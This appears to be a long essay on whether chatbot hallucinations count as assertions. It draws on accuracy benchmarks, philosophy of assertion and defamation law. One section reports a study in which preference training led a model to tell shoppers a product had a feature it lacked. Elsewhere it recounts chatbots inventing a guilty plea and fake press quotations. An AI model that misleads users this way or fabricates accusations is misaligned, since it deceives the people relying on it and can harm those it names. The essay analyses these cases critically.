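*Beyond Questions* (2026) found the same trade-off between precision (how much of a model's output is correct) and recall (how much of what there is to know the output includes). No model did well on both, and the best combined score was 0.452 out of 1. Among ten models of known size, larger ones tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.81 between the score and the logarithm of the size. Size would not be expected to improve the score if the models picked words at random.

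Those tests measure what a model can recall by itself, and the results change when it can search. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) recommends using its short factual questions only to test models without tools, because they are too easy for models with tools.

Google DeepMind's test Humanity's First Exam measures how many easy questions a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%, so even it sometimes gets an easy question wrong.

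The clearest evidence against the comparison with tiles may come from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems whose answers, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had made public. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. One requires simulating a fluid flowing over a flat plate to find the size of the disturbances that form. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess. Even if each answer had only three digits, somebody drawing digits from a bag would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one of the 50 right.

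OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, got 98% of the problems right. Without the web it got 92%, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues note that the problems call for known techniques rather than new ideas, and that some of the physicists had used AI to solve their own problems, so some answers may have leaked. A few leaks seem unlikely to account for scores this high.

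### Little-known people

A physics problem contains, at least in principle, everything needed to solve it, but no amount of calculation will show whether a particular accountant has a criminal conviction. Benchmarks are also easier than real life in this respect. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions for models without tools, chosen for their difficulty, but all of the answers are in Wikipedia, which doesn't cover most accountants.

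Sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to invented facts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, compares their output to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made story. His example in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* is a biography template with blanks for the person's name, nationality, profession and claim to fame. The template fairly describes what happens when a model has no facts about a person, and it explains why an invented career reads just like a real one. It doesn't explain the physics results, or why models usually fill in the blanks correctly for Einstein.

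DeLong (2026), in *Please*, calls the models "compressed correlation engines, not minds", and describes a chatbot that listed a non-existent second volume of a fantasy series and summarised its plot. Such errors are real, but calling the models correlation engines doesn't support the random-tile argument, because a report only has to correlate with a fact to be evidence for it. People are right to leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though the alarm has no mind.

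The correlation between a chatbot's output and the facts may be weak for little-known people. Suppose the chatbot from the start of this section reports a fraud suit for 5% of the accountants who have faced one and for 4% of those who haven't. Its report then raises the probability that an accountant has faced a suit from 1% to only about 1.2%, which is hardly better than the Ouija board. The claim that the output is uninformative could therefore be roughly true for little-known people, who often bring libel suits.

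But the claim would then apply only to certain questions, and a reader can't easily tell which ones. The answer about the accountant has the same tone and layout as an answer about Einstein. Asking again sometimes helps, because a guess is more likely to change than a well-learned fact. DeepSeek gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and ChatGPT changed the date of R.R.'s guilty plea when Volokh asked for its source. But Volokh was already suspicious, and a reader who believes the first answer has no particular reason to ask again.

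## Whether something without beliefs can assert

A defender of the random-tile argument could accept that a chatbot's answers carry information and still deny that anybody asserted that R.R. had pleaded guilty. ChatGPT had no opinion about R.R., and nobody at OpenAI could have vouched for a plea they had never heard of. Several philosophers accept this claim, the speaker claim, but it helps the argument only if people shouldn't take a sentence as fact unless somebody asserted it.

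### What asserting requires

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give the usual explanation, which is that anyone who asserts that it's raining implies that they believe it, and here the speaker goes on to deny believing it.

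Liars don't believe what they say, but lies are assertions too. So philosophers who connect assertion with belief usually require only that the speaker be capable of belief. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) quotes Bernard Williams, who thought that asserting involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

Whether a chatbot can assert then depends on whether it has anything like beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. A state that tracks the truth and affects what the model outputs functions partly as a belief does. Other researchers are more cautious about such results, but even they consider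 it an open question whether models have beliefs.

Paul Grice's account, from 1957, is more demanding. To assert that R.R. pleaded guilty, a speaker must intend that:

1. the listener comes to believe it;
2. the listener recognises that the speaker intends this;
3. the listener believes it partly because of that recognition.

On Grice's account, a speaker must want the listener to recognise the speaker's intention. In one of his examples, somebody leaves a man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make a detective suspect him. This isn't an assertion, because the trick works only if the detective doesn't recognise the intention. A chatbot could hardly meet Grice's condition without some grasp of other people's thoughts, and in 2024 Williams and Bayne judged that models' ability to reason about minds was "at best brittle". They also cite evidence that people often talk without much reasoning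 of this kind, so Grice's account may exclude a good deal of ordinary human conversation.

Other philosophers define assertion by its rules, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative. Timothy Williamson's rule is to assert only what you know. Rival versions require belief, good evidence or truth. A person who breaks the rule still asserts something, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. So the fact that ChatGPT didn't know whether R.R. had pleaded guilty doesn't show that it asserted nothing. If the rule applies to ChatGPT at all, ChatGPT made an improper assertion.

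On Robert Brandom's account, someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment to defend it or withdraw it when other people ask for reasons. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots behave this way "to an impressive degree". The invented press quotations that ChatGPT gave Volokh took the form of such a defence. It's harder to see how a chatbot could be bound by a commitment, because it doesn't risk losing friends or a lawsuit, as a person does, when it can't support an accusation.

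### Testing models on Moore's sentences

Zheng and colleagues tested whether 12 models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying the words. They wrote 200 sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether a speaker called Robin, who had said this sincerely, made sense. The models accepted these sentences less often than ones ending "but that's okay" and more often than contradictions ending "but it isn't". People rank them in the same order. (The one exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering.)

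The researchers then changed the setting so that Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a school worksheet and added "but I don't believe that". Acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned first. The same change raised acceptance of the "that's okay" sentences by only 15 points, or 6 with reasoning. Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them aloud.

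They didn't seem to get there by thinking about Robin, though. A listener who reasons about a speaker should follow the rule

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here L(s | u) is the probability that a speaker who says u is in state s, P(s) is the probability of that state before the listener hears u, and S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u. If the speaker would never say u in some state, S(u | s) is zero, and the listener should rule that state out.

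Zheng and colleagues asked the models what they could say in various states, and separately asked which states a speaker named Robin could be in, given what she said. For a speaker whose evidence supported a statement but who believed the opposite, the models allowed only a denial of the statement. But when Robin said "it is so, but I don't believe it", the same models answered that she might be in that state. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time, so they had apparently recognised Moore's paradox and applied what they had learned about it.

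This result counts against the view that chatbots assert things in Grice's sense, which depends on reasoning about the other person. It is more mixed for rule-based accounts of assertion, because the models' choices of what to say did fit the rule "say what you believe".

### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that language models do not assert. They hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and other speakers can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. A base model fails the first requirement because it was trained only to produce probable text. A model trained to be correct may meet that requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still can't be sanctioned.

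In Williams and Bayne's account of the reasoning, people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how accurate a chatbot is, and preference training makes some models responsive to people's ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, since it probably isn't conscious and doesn't care about itself or its surroundings. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people press a button enough times to report wrong readings. Few people would call its readings assertions, even though it responds to criticism. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann also denies that today's models perform speech acts, partly because they have no interests of their own.

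The trouble with this argument is that some human speakers have nothing to lose either. Suppose somebody opens an anonymous account, accuses a neighbour of theft and never uses the account again. Nobody can damage the poster's credibility, but the accusation is surely an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the poster is at least a being with interests. That seems right, but whether a speaker meets the requirement then depends on what kind of being the speaker is, which a reader can't tell from the post.

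Williams and Bayne take a halfway position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as toddlers do. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" may not fully understand the word, and has little idea of what listeners know or of the rules about telling the truth. But the child is doing something close to asserting. Chatbots also partly have some of the abilities involved in asserting. They switch between answering, joking and telling stories, and people who complain about hallucinations assume that some outputs, unlike the stories, present things as facts.

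Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, object that asserting doesn't come in degrees, any more than promising or betting does. This is hard to believe in the case of children, since there is no obvious day on which a child's "zoo!" becomes an assertion. Even if language models only partly assert, it doesn't follow that people should ignore their output. A nursery teacher who hears a two-year-old say "Mummy crash car" will reasonably suspect an accident.

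### The bullshit thesis

Another way to deny that a chatbot means what it prints is to call its output bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this word for what people say without caring whether it is true, as when a student writes an essay about a book he hasn't read. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied it to ChatGPT in a 2024 article, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* discusses. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker means to mislead people about his aims, and "soft" if he is merely indifferent to the truth.

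"ChatGPT is bullshit" confidently classes ChatGPT's output as at least soft bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for whether it is true. It argues that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to convey truths, or has the ones its design suggests, which are to sound like a person rather than to be right. The weak point is the assumption about design, because developers can train a model to be correct, and researchers can measure how closely its claims then follow its own estimates of what is true.

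Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did so with a "Bullshit Index",

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement and whether it tells the user that the statement is true. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 90% and two others 10%. If it calls the likely pair true and the unlikely pair false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it calls one statement from each pair true, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it calls the likely pair false and the unlikely pair true, r is −1 and the index is 0 again, because a consistent liar follows the truth as closely as an honest person does.

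In one of their experiments, an AI assistant helped people to shop. Liang and colleagues controlled what the assistant could see about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. They compared a model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users straight away:

| What the assistant could see | Told the customer the feature was there, before | After |
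|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues think the model could still estimate the truth about as well as before but had become less committed to reporting it.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats this indifference as built into preference training, which rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". The shopping experiment supports the worry about rewarding satisfaction. But before that training, the same model's claims followed the product information fairly well, so software that predicts words isn't inherently indifferent to truth. Liang and colleagues also used small, now old models for this part of their work. Rewarding correct answers instead of customer satisfaction might produce a very different result.

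Even if every chatbot answer were bullshit, it wouldn't follow that readers should hear no claims in the answers. A student who writes an essay on a book he hasn't read hopes that the examiner will take it for knowledge. In a passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." He passes himself off as someone who is trying to tell the truth. *The Polite Liar* defines bullshit by what governs its "assertoric force", which presupposes that bullshit has such force. If a man at a party says that his neighbour has been to prison, without caring whether it's true, the guests have still heard an accusation.

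It would also be an odd label for a defendant to adopt, since reckless disregard for the truth is one form of actual malice. (The disregard would have to be the company's, not the model's.)

### Speaking for the company

It's also possible that someone other than the machine asserts the output. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". In his example, as Williams and Bayne retell it, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour is the one making the request, even though she does the talking. If a chatbot speaks for its company in this way, the speaker claim is false.

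The difficulty is that the father knows what he wants, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted to say that R.R. had pleaded guilty. Assertion by proxy is easier to accept where an organisation has endorsed a system's outputs in advance. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines. A driver who is fined can reasonably say that the police have accused her of speeding, even if no officer has looked at her case.

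Butlin and Viebahn also object that someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion, and ChatGPT had no script about R.R. A spokesperson who chooses the words makes assertions about what the employer thinks, and so needs the abilities that chatbots may lack. The objection works against the idea that the chatbot itself is a spokesperson, but it seems weaker against the police example, which depends mostly on the department's decision to stand behind the fines.

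*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves cases in which nobody owes the listener an answer for what the machine "said". It concludes that either the machines don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility that covers them. But people can be responsible for something without having asserted anything. The maker of a kettle that gives electric shocks has to answer for it, although nobody made an assertion. The paper is about a speaker's responsibility to a listener, which is different, but the maker's responsibility may be enough for the person who got the shock.

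Suppose a citizen asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that before a machine answers yes or no to such a question, there should be a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. The chatbot doesn't have to believe anything to meet this requirement, but the precaution would be pointless if nobody could reasonably rely on the answer.

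### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a position close to the speaker claim. Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the chatbot has no communicative intentions and follows no linguistic conventions. But people treat the output as meaningful. They are either deluded or playing along with a kind of fiction in which a character called ChatGPT or Siri is talking to them, and Mallory finds the second more plausible.

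The main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it, and he attributed this to delusion. Mallory compares the secretary to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and adds that she may just have wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

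Mallory separates make-believe that people enjoy for its own sake from make-believe that they use to learn about the world. If I tell you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we both pretend that Italy is a boot, and you find out where Crotone is. Similarly, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou. Mallory argues that any theory of chatbots has to explain how people can gain knowledge from them. So people may be pretending about who is speaking without pretending about what is said. A libel defendant might argue that nobody sues over a villain in a play, but R.R. is a real person, even if the character speaking may be fictional.

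Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account puts chatbots on a par with pocket calculators, which also give answers without meaning anything by them. The comparison may be unfair to chatbots, but it gives people little reason to disregard their output. A more serious problem is that many users may not be pretending. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is a person, is mistaken. But an employer who asks ChatGPT about a job applicant might know that it is software and still think of the exchange as looking something up.

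### Facts from things that assert nothing

Schlangen (2025) suggests looking at how effective a machine's utterances are as speech acts, instead of arguing about unclear notions like "meaning" and "understanding". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a theory of assertion describes its deep properties, such as an intention or a commitment, but assertions must also have surface properties that let a competent speaker recognise them, such as a verb in the indicative mood. "R.R. pleaded guilty in 2019" has the surface properties even if a chatbot printed it. To check for the deep properties, a reader would have to settle a dispute that is still open among philosophers.

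Readers may not need to settle whether something without beliefs can assert, because people learn facts from things that assert nothing. A thermometer has no beliefs, but someone who reads −5°C on it is still right to put on a coat. A defender of the speaker claim can reply that she infers the temperature from an instrument, as she might infer rain from a wet pavement, rather than taking anyone's word for it. That distinction is fair, but she still ends up with a belief about the weather, even though the thermometer doesn't produce a sentence that could be false.

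A printed timetable can make assertions, though it has no beliefs. Suppose a railway company's software works out the timetable overnight, and nobody reads the line about the 8:14 to Oxford before a passenger finds it. She is right to take it as fact, and if there is no such train, she will blame the company. The defender might say that the company asserts the whole timetable by proxy. The random-tile argument has a problem whether or not that is true. If the company does assert the line, then a company can assert a sentence that none of its employees has ever seen, and it no longer follows that nobody asserted the chatbot's output. If the company doesn't assert it, then people rightly take facts from sentences that nobody asserted.

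Credit reports are an even closer comparison because they can damage a named person. A credit agency's software might confuse two women called Maria Lopez and add one's missed payments to the other's report. As with the court's faulty list of convictions, no employee would have written or believed the false entry, but a bank could still refuse the second woman a loan because of it. In the United States, she can dispute the entry, and the agency then has to investigate it.

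The best reply is that a credit report passes on records from lenders, who asserted them, whereas a chatbot can print a guilty plea that appears in no record. This difference makes the report a better source. But no lender asserted that the *second* Maria Lopez missed a payment. The software produced that claim, and the bank could not tell it from the true entries around it.

Not everything that produces words without asserting them deserves belief. Mallory mentions alphabet spaghetti and the Ouija board, which friends can enjoy as a game as long as none of them believes its messages come from the dead. The spaghetti, the timetable and the credit report all lack a speaker, so the lack of one can't be what separates the sources to believe from the ones to ignore. People have to go by other things, such as how often the source is right and who vouches for it.

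How people take a parrot's words can depend on what its owner does. If a pub landlord teaches his parrot to say "Jones waters his beer", about the landlord across the road, the parrot asserts nothing, and no customer will take its word about the beer. But they may well conclude that the landlord is accusing Jones, and he would find it hard to shift responsibility to the parrot. If the parrot had picked up the phrase from a passing drunk, the customers would have less reason to think anything of it. If the landlord then puts up a sign saying "Ask the parrot about local businesses", charges a pound a question, and the parrot turns out to be right nine times in ten, the customers have good reason to wonder about Jones's beer, although the parrot understands no more about it than before.

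## The legal test and the analogies set against it

If Jones sued the landlord over what the parrot told customers, an American court would apply the reasonable-reader test. Under that test, the court decides whether a reasonable person, taking the words in context, could understand them as stating actual facts about Jones. It wouldn't need a theory of assertion to do this. Judges developed the test in cases about a wrestling coach, a beauty queen, a preacher and a cable news host, and AI companies now rely on it to defend their chatbots.

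### How courts recognise a statement of fact

Michael Milkovich coached a high-school team in Ohio that got into a brawl at a match in 1974. He testified about it at a hearing and later in court, and the judge lifted his team's suspension. The next day a local sports columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued, and the newspaper replied that the column was only opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990) that a reasonable person could read the column as accusing him of perjury.

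The Court refused to create a general exemption for opinions. Someone who says "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lies, so the sentence can hurt Jones as much as "Jones is a liar" does. But a mayor can't sue someone for saying that the mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, because nobody could prove that statement false.

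The Court also protects words that readers couldn't reasonably interpret as stating facts, which covers most exaggeration and insult. In an earlier case, people at council meetings called a property developer's bargaining position "blackmail", and the local paper reported it. The Court held that "even the most careless reader" would have seen that nobody was accusing him of a crime. According to a 2016 assessment quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, media lawyers began writing "rhetorical hyperbole" instead of "opinion" in their briefs after the Milkovich ruling, and most courts reached the results they would have reached anyway.

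Fiction about real people can also fall outside libel law. Penthouse once printed a story about a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming whose sexual acts made a man levitate, and a jury found that the story referred to a real Miss Wyoming named Pring. In Pring v. Penthouse (1982), a federal appeals court threw out her case because nobody could take the story literally. The test is whether readers could reasonably understand the words, in context, as describing actual facts. A label such as "fiction" or "humor" doesn't settle that, according to a passage from the ruling on a University of Oregon course page. One judge dissented, arguing that the sexual acts were possible even though levitation isn't, and that a publisher shouldn't escape liability by adding fantasy to an accusation.

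In 1983 *Hustler* ran a mock Campari advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled that his "first time" had been with his mother, drunk, in an outhouse. Small print read "ad parody - not to be taken seriously". The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

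The case most useful to AI companies is about Rachel Maddow. In 2019 The Daily Beast reported that an employee of One America News (OAN), a conservative channel, also wrote for Sputnik, a news organisation financed by the Russian state. Maddow told the story on her show with obvious delight and added that OAN "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". OAN's owner, Herring Networks, sued. The appeals court's opinion, published as Justia's *Herring Networks, Inc. v. Maddow* (2021), lists three factors:

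1. whether the general tenor of the work shows that the speaker isn't asserting a fact;
2. whether the speaker's language is figurative or exaggerated;
3. whether anyone could prove the statement true or false.

The third factor favoured Herring, because the claim that OAN takes Russian money can be proved true or false. The other two favoured Maddow. Her viewers expected opinions from her, and she stated the undisputed facts just before and after the exaggeration, so they could see what she was exaggerating. The court contrasted her with Andy Rooney, who had complained on television that a windshield treatment called Rain-X "didn't work". Rooney was joking too, but his joke depended on the product really not working, so the humour didn't protect him.

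All three factors suggest that ChatGPT's answer about R.R. is an assertion of fact. It reads like a news report, "pleaded guilty" isn't a figure of speech, and court records would show whether he did. A company defending the answer would therefore have to rely on the wider context, including what people know about chatbots. Maddow's case gives that defense some support, because context outweighed the fact that her statement could be checked and contained the word "literally". Goldman (2021), in *Cable News Shows Are Defamation-Free Zones*, summarizes the ruling as saying that everyone basically knows Maddow doesn't try to convey facts. A company could say the same of its chatbot. But Maddow's viewers had also been given the true story, whereas someone who reads that R.R. pleaded guilty usually has nothing to compare it with.

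Herring also had evidence that at least one person took Maddow literally. Chris Matthews, another host on her network, had told his viewers that OAN was "Russian owned" and retracted it after the commercial break. The court refused to consider this or a linguist's report because Maddow's motion challenged only the legal adequacy of the complaint. So a judge can decide what a reasonable viewer would think without hearing evidence about actual viewers.

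### Volokh's rebuttal

Volokh answered the Scrabble comparison on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2023 and updated his answer in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024). It goes roughly like this:

1. What matters is how the words would reasonably appear, whatever the defendant calls them.
2. AI companies sell their systems as sources of fact. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's high scores on the bar exam and the SAT so that people would trust it, and can't then tell a court that the output is "all just Jabberwocky".
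3. Everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, but everyone knows that newspapers do too, and people can still sue newspapers.
4. If OpenAI had sold ChatGPT as a fun toy, "a sort of verbal kaleidoscope", a court might see the output differently. But then it probably wouldn't have raised $13 billion.
5. Some people know so much about hallucinations that they wouldn't take anything from a chatbot as factual. Libel law goes by the "average lay reader", not by technical experts.

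The last step weakens the random-tile argument most, because the scepticism of technically savvy people gives a court little evidence of how an ordinary employer would read the answer.

The advertising argument is weaker than it looks. A bar exam score is evidence that a chatbot can answer some legal questions correctly, but not that it can correctly identify who has a criminal record, and OpenAI could say that it never advertised background checks. Still, an ordinary reader might well assume that software able to pass the bar exam wouldn't produce a made-up guilty plea, and the company benefits from that assumption.

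Newspapers aren't a perfect comparison either. Readers generally assume that a reporter checked a newspaper story, whereas nobody checked ChatGPT's answer about R.R. That is a good reason to trust newspapers more, but Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* that a publisher doesn't escape libel law by being untrustworthy. He imagines a notoriously unreliable gossip sheet, the Daily Tattler, which reports a rumour that a certain doctor has a conviction for child molestation and wrongly cites the Miami Herald. Some patients believe it and leave. The doctor can sue the Tattler even though those patients may be gullible.

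The reasonable-reader test concerns whether such a reader would take what a chatbot prints about R.R. as a factual claim, not whether the reader would believe it. A known liar who accuses his neighbour of theft has made a factual claim, even if nobody believes him. Judges sometimes blur the two questions. In Falwell's case, for example, the appeals court understood the jury to have found that the parody "was not reasonably believable".

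### Rumours, hedges and warnings

The Tattler's "rumor has it" warns readers that the claim may be false, but that warning wouldn't protect the Tattler from liability. Volokh collects the relevant law in a post on disclaimers at The Volokh Conspiracy. A California court held that repeating a slander has the same effect as the original slander, even if the speaker calls it a rumor. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, goes further and holds people liable for repeating a libel even if they add that they don't believe it. By the same reasoning, someone who writes that a named woman was convicted of embezzlement can be liable even if they admit that their memory may be faulty. A newspaper also couldn't protect itself with a front-page notice that some of its stories may be wrong.

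Some courts make an exception for neutral reporting of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. Another exception covers someone who warns a friend about a rumour that her employee is a thief. Volokh argues that courts would not need these exceptions if expressing doubt were enough to avoid liability. Neither exception would be much help in R.R.'s case, because no organisation had made the charge that ChatGPT reported, and ChatGPT was not a friend of his employer.

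Terms of service can put the risk of errors on users who agree to them, but R.R. never did. A warning can therefore protect the company against him only by changing how readers understand the output.

There is a reasonable argument that enough warnings can change whether a statement counts as an assertion of fact. The two dissenting justices in Milkovich, in an opinion reproduced by the University of Virginia, pointed out that the column's readers "are signaled repeatedly" that the columnist didn't know what Milkovich had said in court and was guessing. English courts read a statement as a whole, taking the "bane and antidote" together, so reassuring words in one place can cancel an accusation in another. Solicitors Journal's *AI hallucinations* suggests that developers could perhaps train a model to add heavy caveats to anything negative, as a journalist afraid of lawsuits might.

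A defendant could also argue that the rumour cases don't apply. Someone who passes on a rumour implies that other people are saying it, which gives listeners some reason to suspect that it's true. A warning that a chatbot hallucinates means that perhaps nobody has ever made the claim. On this view, a reader who has seen the warning often enough should give a chatbot's accusation less weight than a rumour. OpenAI won the Walters case partly because of its warnings, so judges may find this sort of argument persuasive.

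The columnist in Milkovich stated the facts behind his guess, so readers could judge it for themselves. The notice under a chatbot's prompt box is the same whether the question is about the capital of Australia or R.R.'s criminal record, so readers can't tell from it which answer to doubt. People who keep getting correct answers above such a notice will probably learn to ignore it. A warning in the answer itself, such as "I found no court record of this plea and may have invented it", would work much better, though it's hard to see why a company would then want its chatbot to print the accusation.

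The wording of a disclaimer also matters. Hustler stated in small print that its story wasn't true. "May be inaccurate" means only that an answer could be false, and such answers could still be true most of the time. The fraud reports in the earlier worked example are right two times in three, so "may be inaccurate" is a correct description of them, but an employer would still have good reason to worry about one.

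### A first stab at the facts

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, which is that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first stab at research that the user then checks. The law already protects some tentative accusations for this reason. Someone who thinks a neighbour is beating his children can tell the police without fear of a lawsuit over an honest mistake, because investigating is the police's job. Perhaps chatbot users should likewise get as much information as possible and investigate it themselves.

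Volokh takes this argument seriously but rejects it, because many users will stop at the first answer, particularly when they have little at stake. He imagines an AI search summary wrongly reporting that a court found a Dr. Jane Schmane guilty of malpractice. A prospective patient probably won't check, because they lose almost nothing by choosing one of the many other doctors. But together, these patients could ruin her practice. More accurate chatbots would make the problem worse, since people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

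The legal protection for accusations also comes with safeguards. Courts and similar bodies can punish lying witnesses and strike false statements from the record, and they give the accused person a hearing. Dr. Schmane has none of these safeguards and may never find out why her patients left. Other privileges cover only statements made to a narrow audience for a particular purpose, whereas a chatbot will repeat the accusation to anyone who asks.

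The first-stab argument doesn't fit well with the comparison to Scrabble tiles. A detective follows up a tip because it makes some possibility more likely, which a rack of tiles doesn't do. A company that wants protection because its answers are useful leads is conceding that they convey information about the world. It is then asking for a change in the law on grounds of public benefit, which is more honest than asking a court to find that the answers contain no statements.

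Other policy arguments favor such a change. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh worries that insurers may refuse to cover AI companies, which would hurt start-ups more than OpenAI. Companies might also stop their systems from discussing real people at all, even accurately. A reporter usually knows whether the subject of a story is a public figure, who has to prove actual malice, but a chatbot may not be able to tell. Volokh calls this "a hard call". He notes that the legal system has generally allowed lawsuits over defective products in other industries despite similar worries about innovation.

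John Goldberg of Harvard, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, thinks the greater danger is too little liability. He agrees that a warning won't defeat a claim if a reasonable reader would take the answer as factual. But the warning may still help the company later, when the plaintiff has to prove harm. Someone who loses a job because an employer read a hallucination has a strong claim, but a person who only hears from a friend that a chatbot produces a false accusation about them, and doesn't know who else has seen it, will struggle to show that anyone believed it. A prominent warning could make judges even more doubtful. Goldberg also thinks a few court victories for plaintiffs might lead Congress to protect the industry.

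A speaker's lack of belief may not help companies in other countries either. In *Libel via Language Models*, a study of English and Canadian law, Wills (2024) argues that language models undermine common-sense assumptions built into old doctrines, so minor differences between past decisions could become important. One example is the defence of honest opinion. In England, the defence generally fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. In Canada, the main question is whether anyone could honestly have expressed it on the proven facts. If a chatbot calls an accountant incompetent and nobody at the company has ever heard of her, that lack of belief could count against the company in England.

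### Ouija boards, Magic 8 Balls and parrots

The popular comparisons suggest that chatbots belong with things nobody would take seriously. A fair way to test them is to ask the same four questions about each:

| | Does the answer depend on the question? | Does it track the truth? | Do people sell it as information? | Do users know how it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouija board | Yes, through the players' hands | Only as far as the players know it | No, as a game | Some do |
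| Magic 8 Ball | No | No | No, as a toy | Yes |
| Monkeys at typewriters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scrabble or Boggle | No | No | No, as a game | Yes |
| Parrot | Sometimes | Only if its teachers did | No | Roughly |
| Chatbot | Yes | Often, but less for little-known people | Usually | It varies |

The monkeys are the easiest to dismiss. Nobody asks them anything, and their typing would be the same whatever R.R. had done.

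The Scrabble and Boggle analogies have a further problem because a person makes the words in those games. Scrabble players choose how to arrange their tiles, so if THIEF appears on the board next to somebody's name, a player put it there. Boggle players look for words in a grid of shaken letter dice. Volokh only asked a question, and he got back a complete accusation that R.R. had pleaded guilty, with a date and a charge.

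A Magic 8 Ball is a toy with a 20-sided die floating inside it. Ten of the faces mean yes, five mean no and five are evasive ("Reply hazy try again"). If you ask whether R.R. is a criminal, you will get a yes about half the time, as you would with any other question. The answer also can't contain an accusation that the person holding the toy hasn't already thought of, whereas ChatGPT produced details of R.R.'s supposed crimes that Volokh had never mentioned.

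The Ouija board is a more interesting comparison because its messages can have a small connection with the facts. Players push the pointer without noticing, so the board can spell out things that one of them knows or suspects. If a player had read about a real conviction, the message might be true. But the information comes from the players, whereas a chatbot can tell its user something that nobody in the room knew.

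The parrot is the closest analogy because it repeats what it has heard and can learn to respond to particular questions, but it doesn't normally combine phrases into a new biography of a stranger.

Chatbots would not necessarily be harmless even if users understood them as well as they understand a Magic 8 Ball. Suppose a company sells employers a modified ball for checking job applicants. It contains hidden magnets, which the company sets using court records so that the die gives the right answer nine times in ten. On the box, the company explains the mechanism in full, calls the ball a reference work and warns that answers may be wrong. An employer who asks whether an applicant has a fraud conviction and sees "Yes" would be foolish to ignore the answer because it came from a die.

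The company might then rename the ball a novelty toy and change nothing else. Employers who knew it was accurate would keep using it to check applicants, and under the approach in Pring the new label wouldn't settle how they could reasonably understand its answers. Volokh's concession about toys is therefore a little too generous. If ChatGPT had been released as a "verbal kaleidoscope" but answered most questions correctly, people would soon have started using it to look things up.

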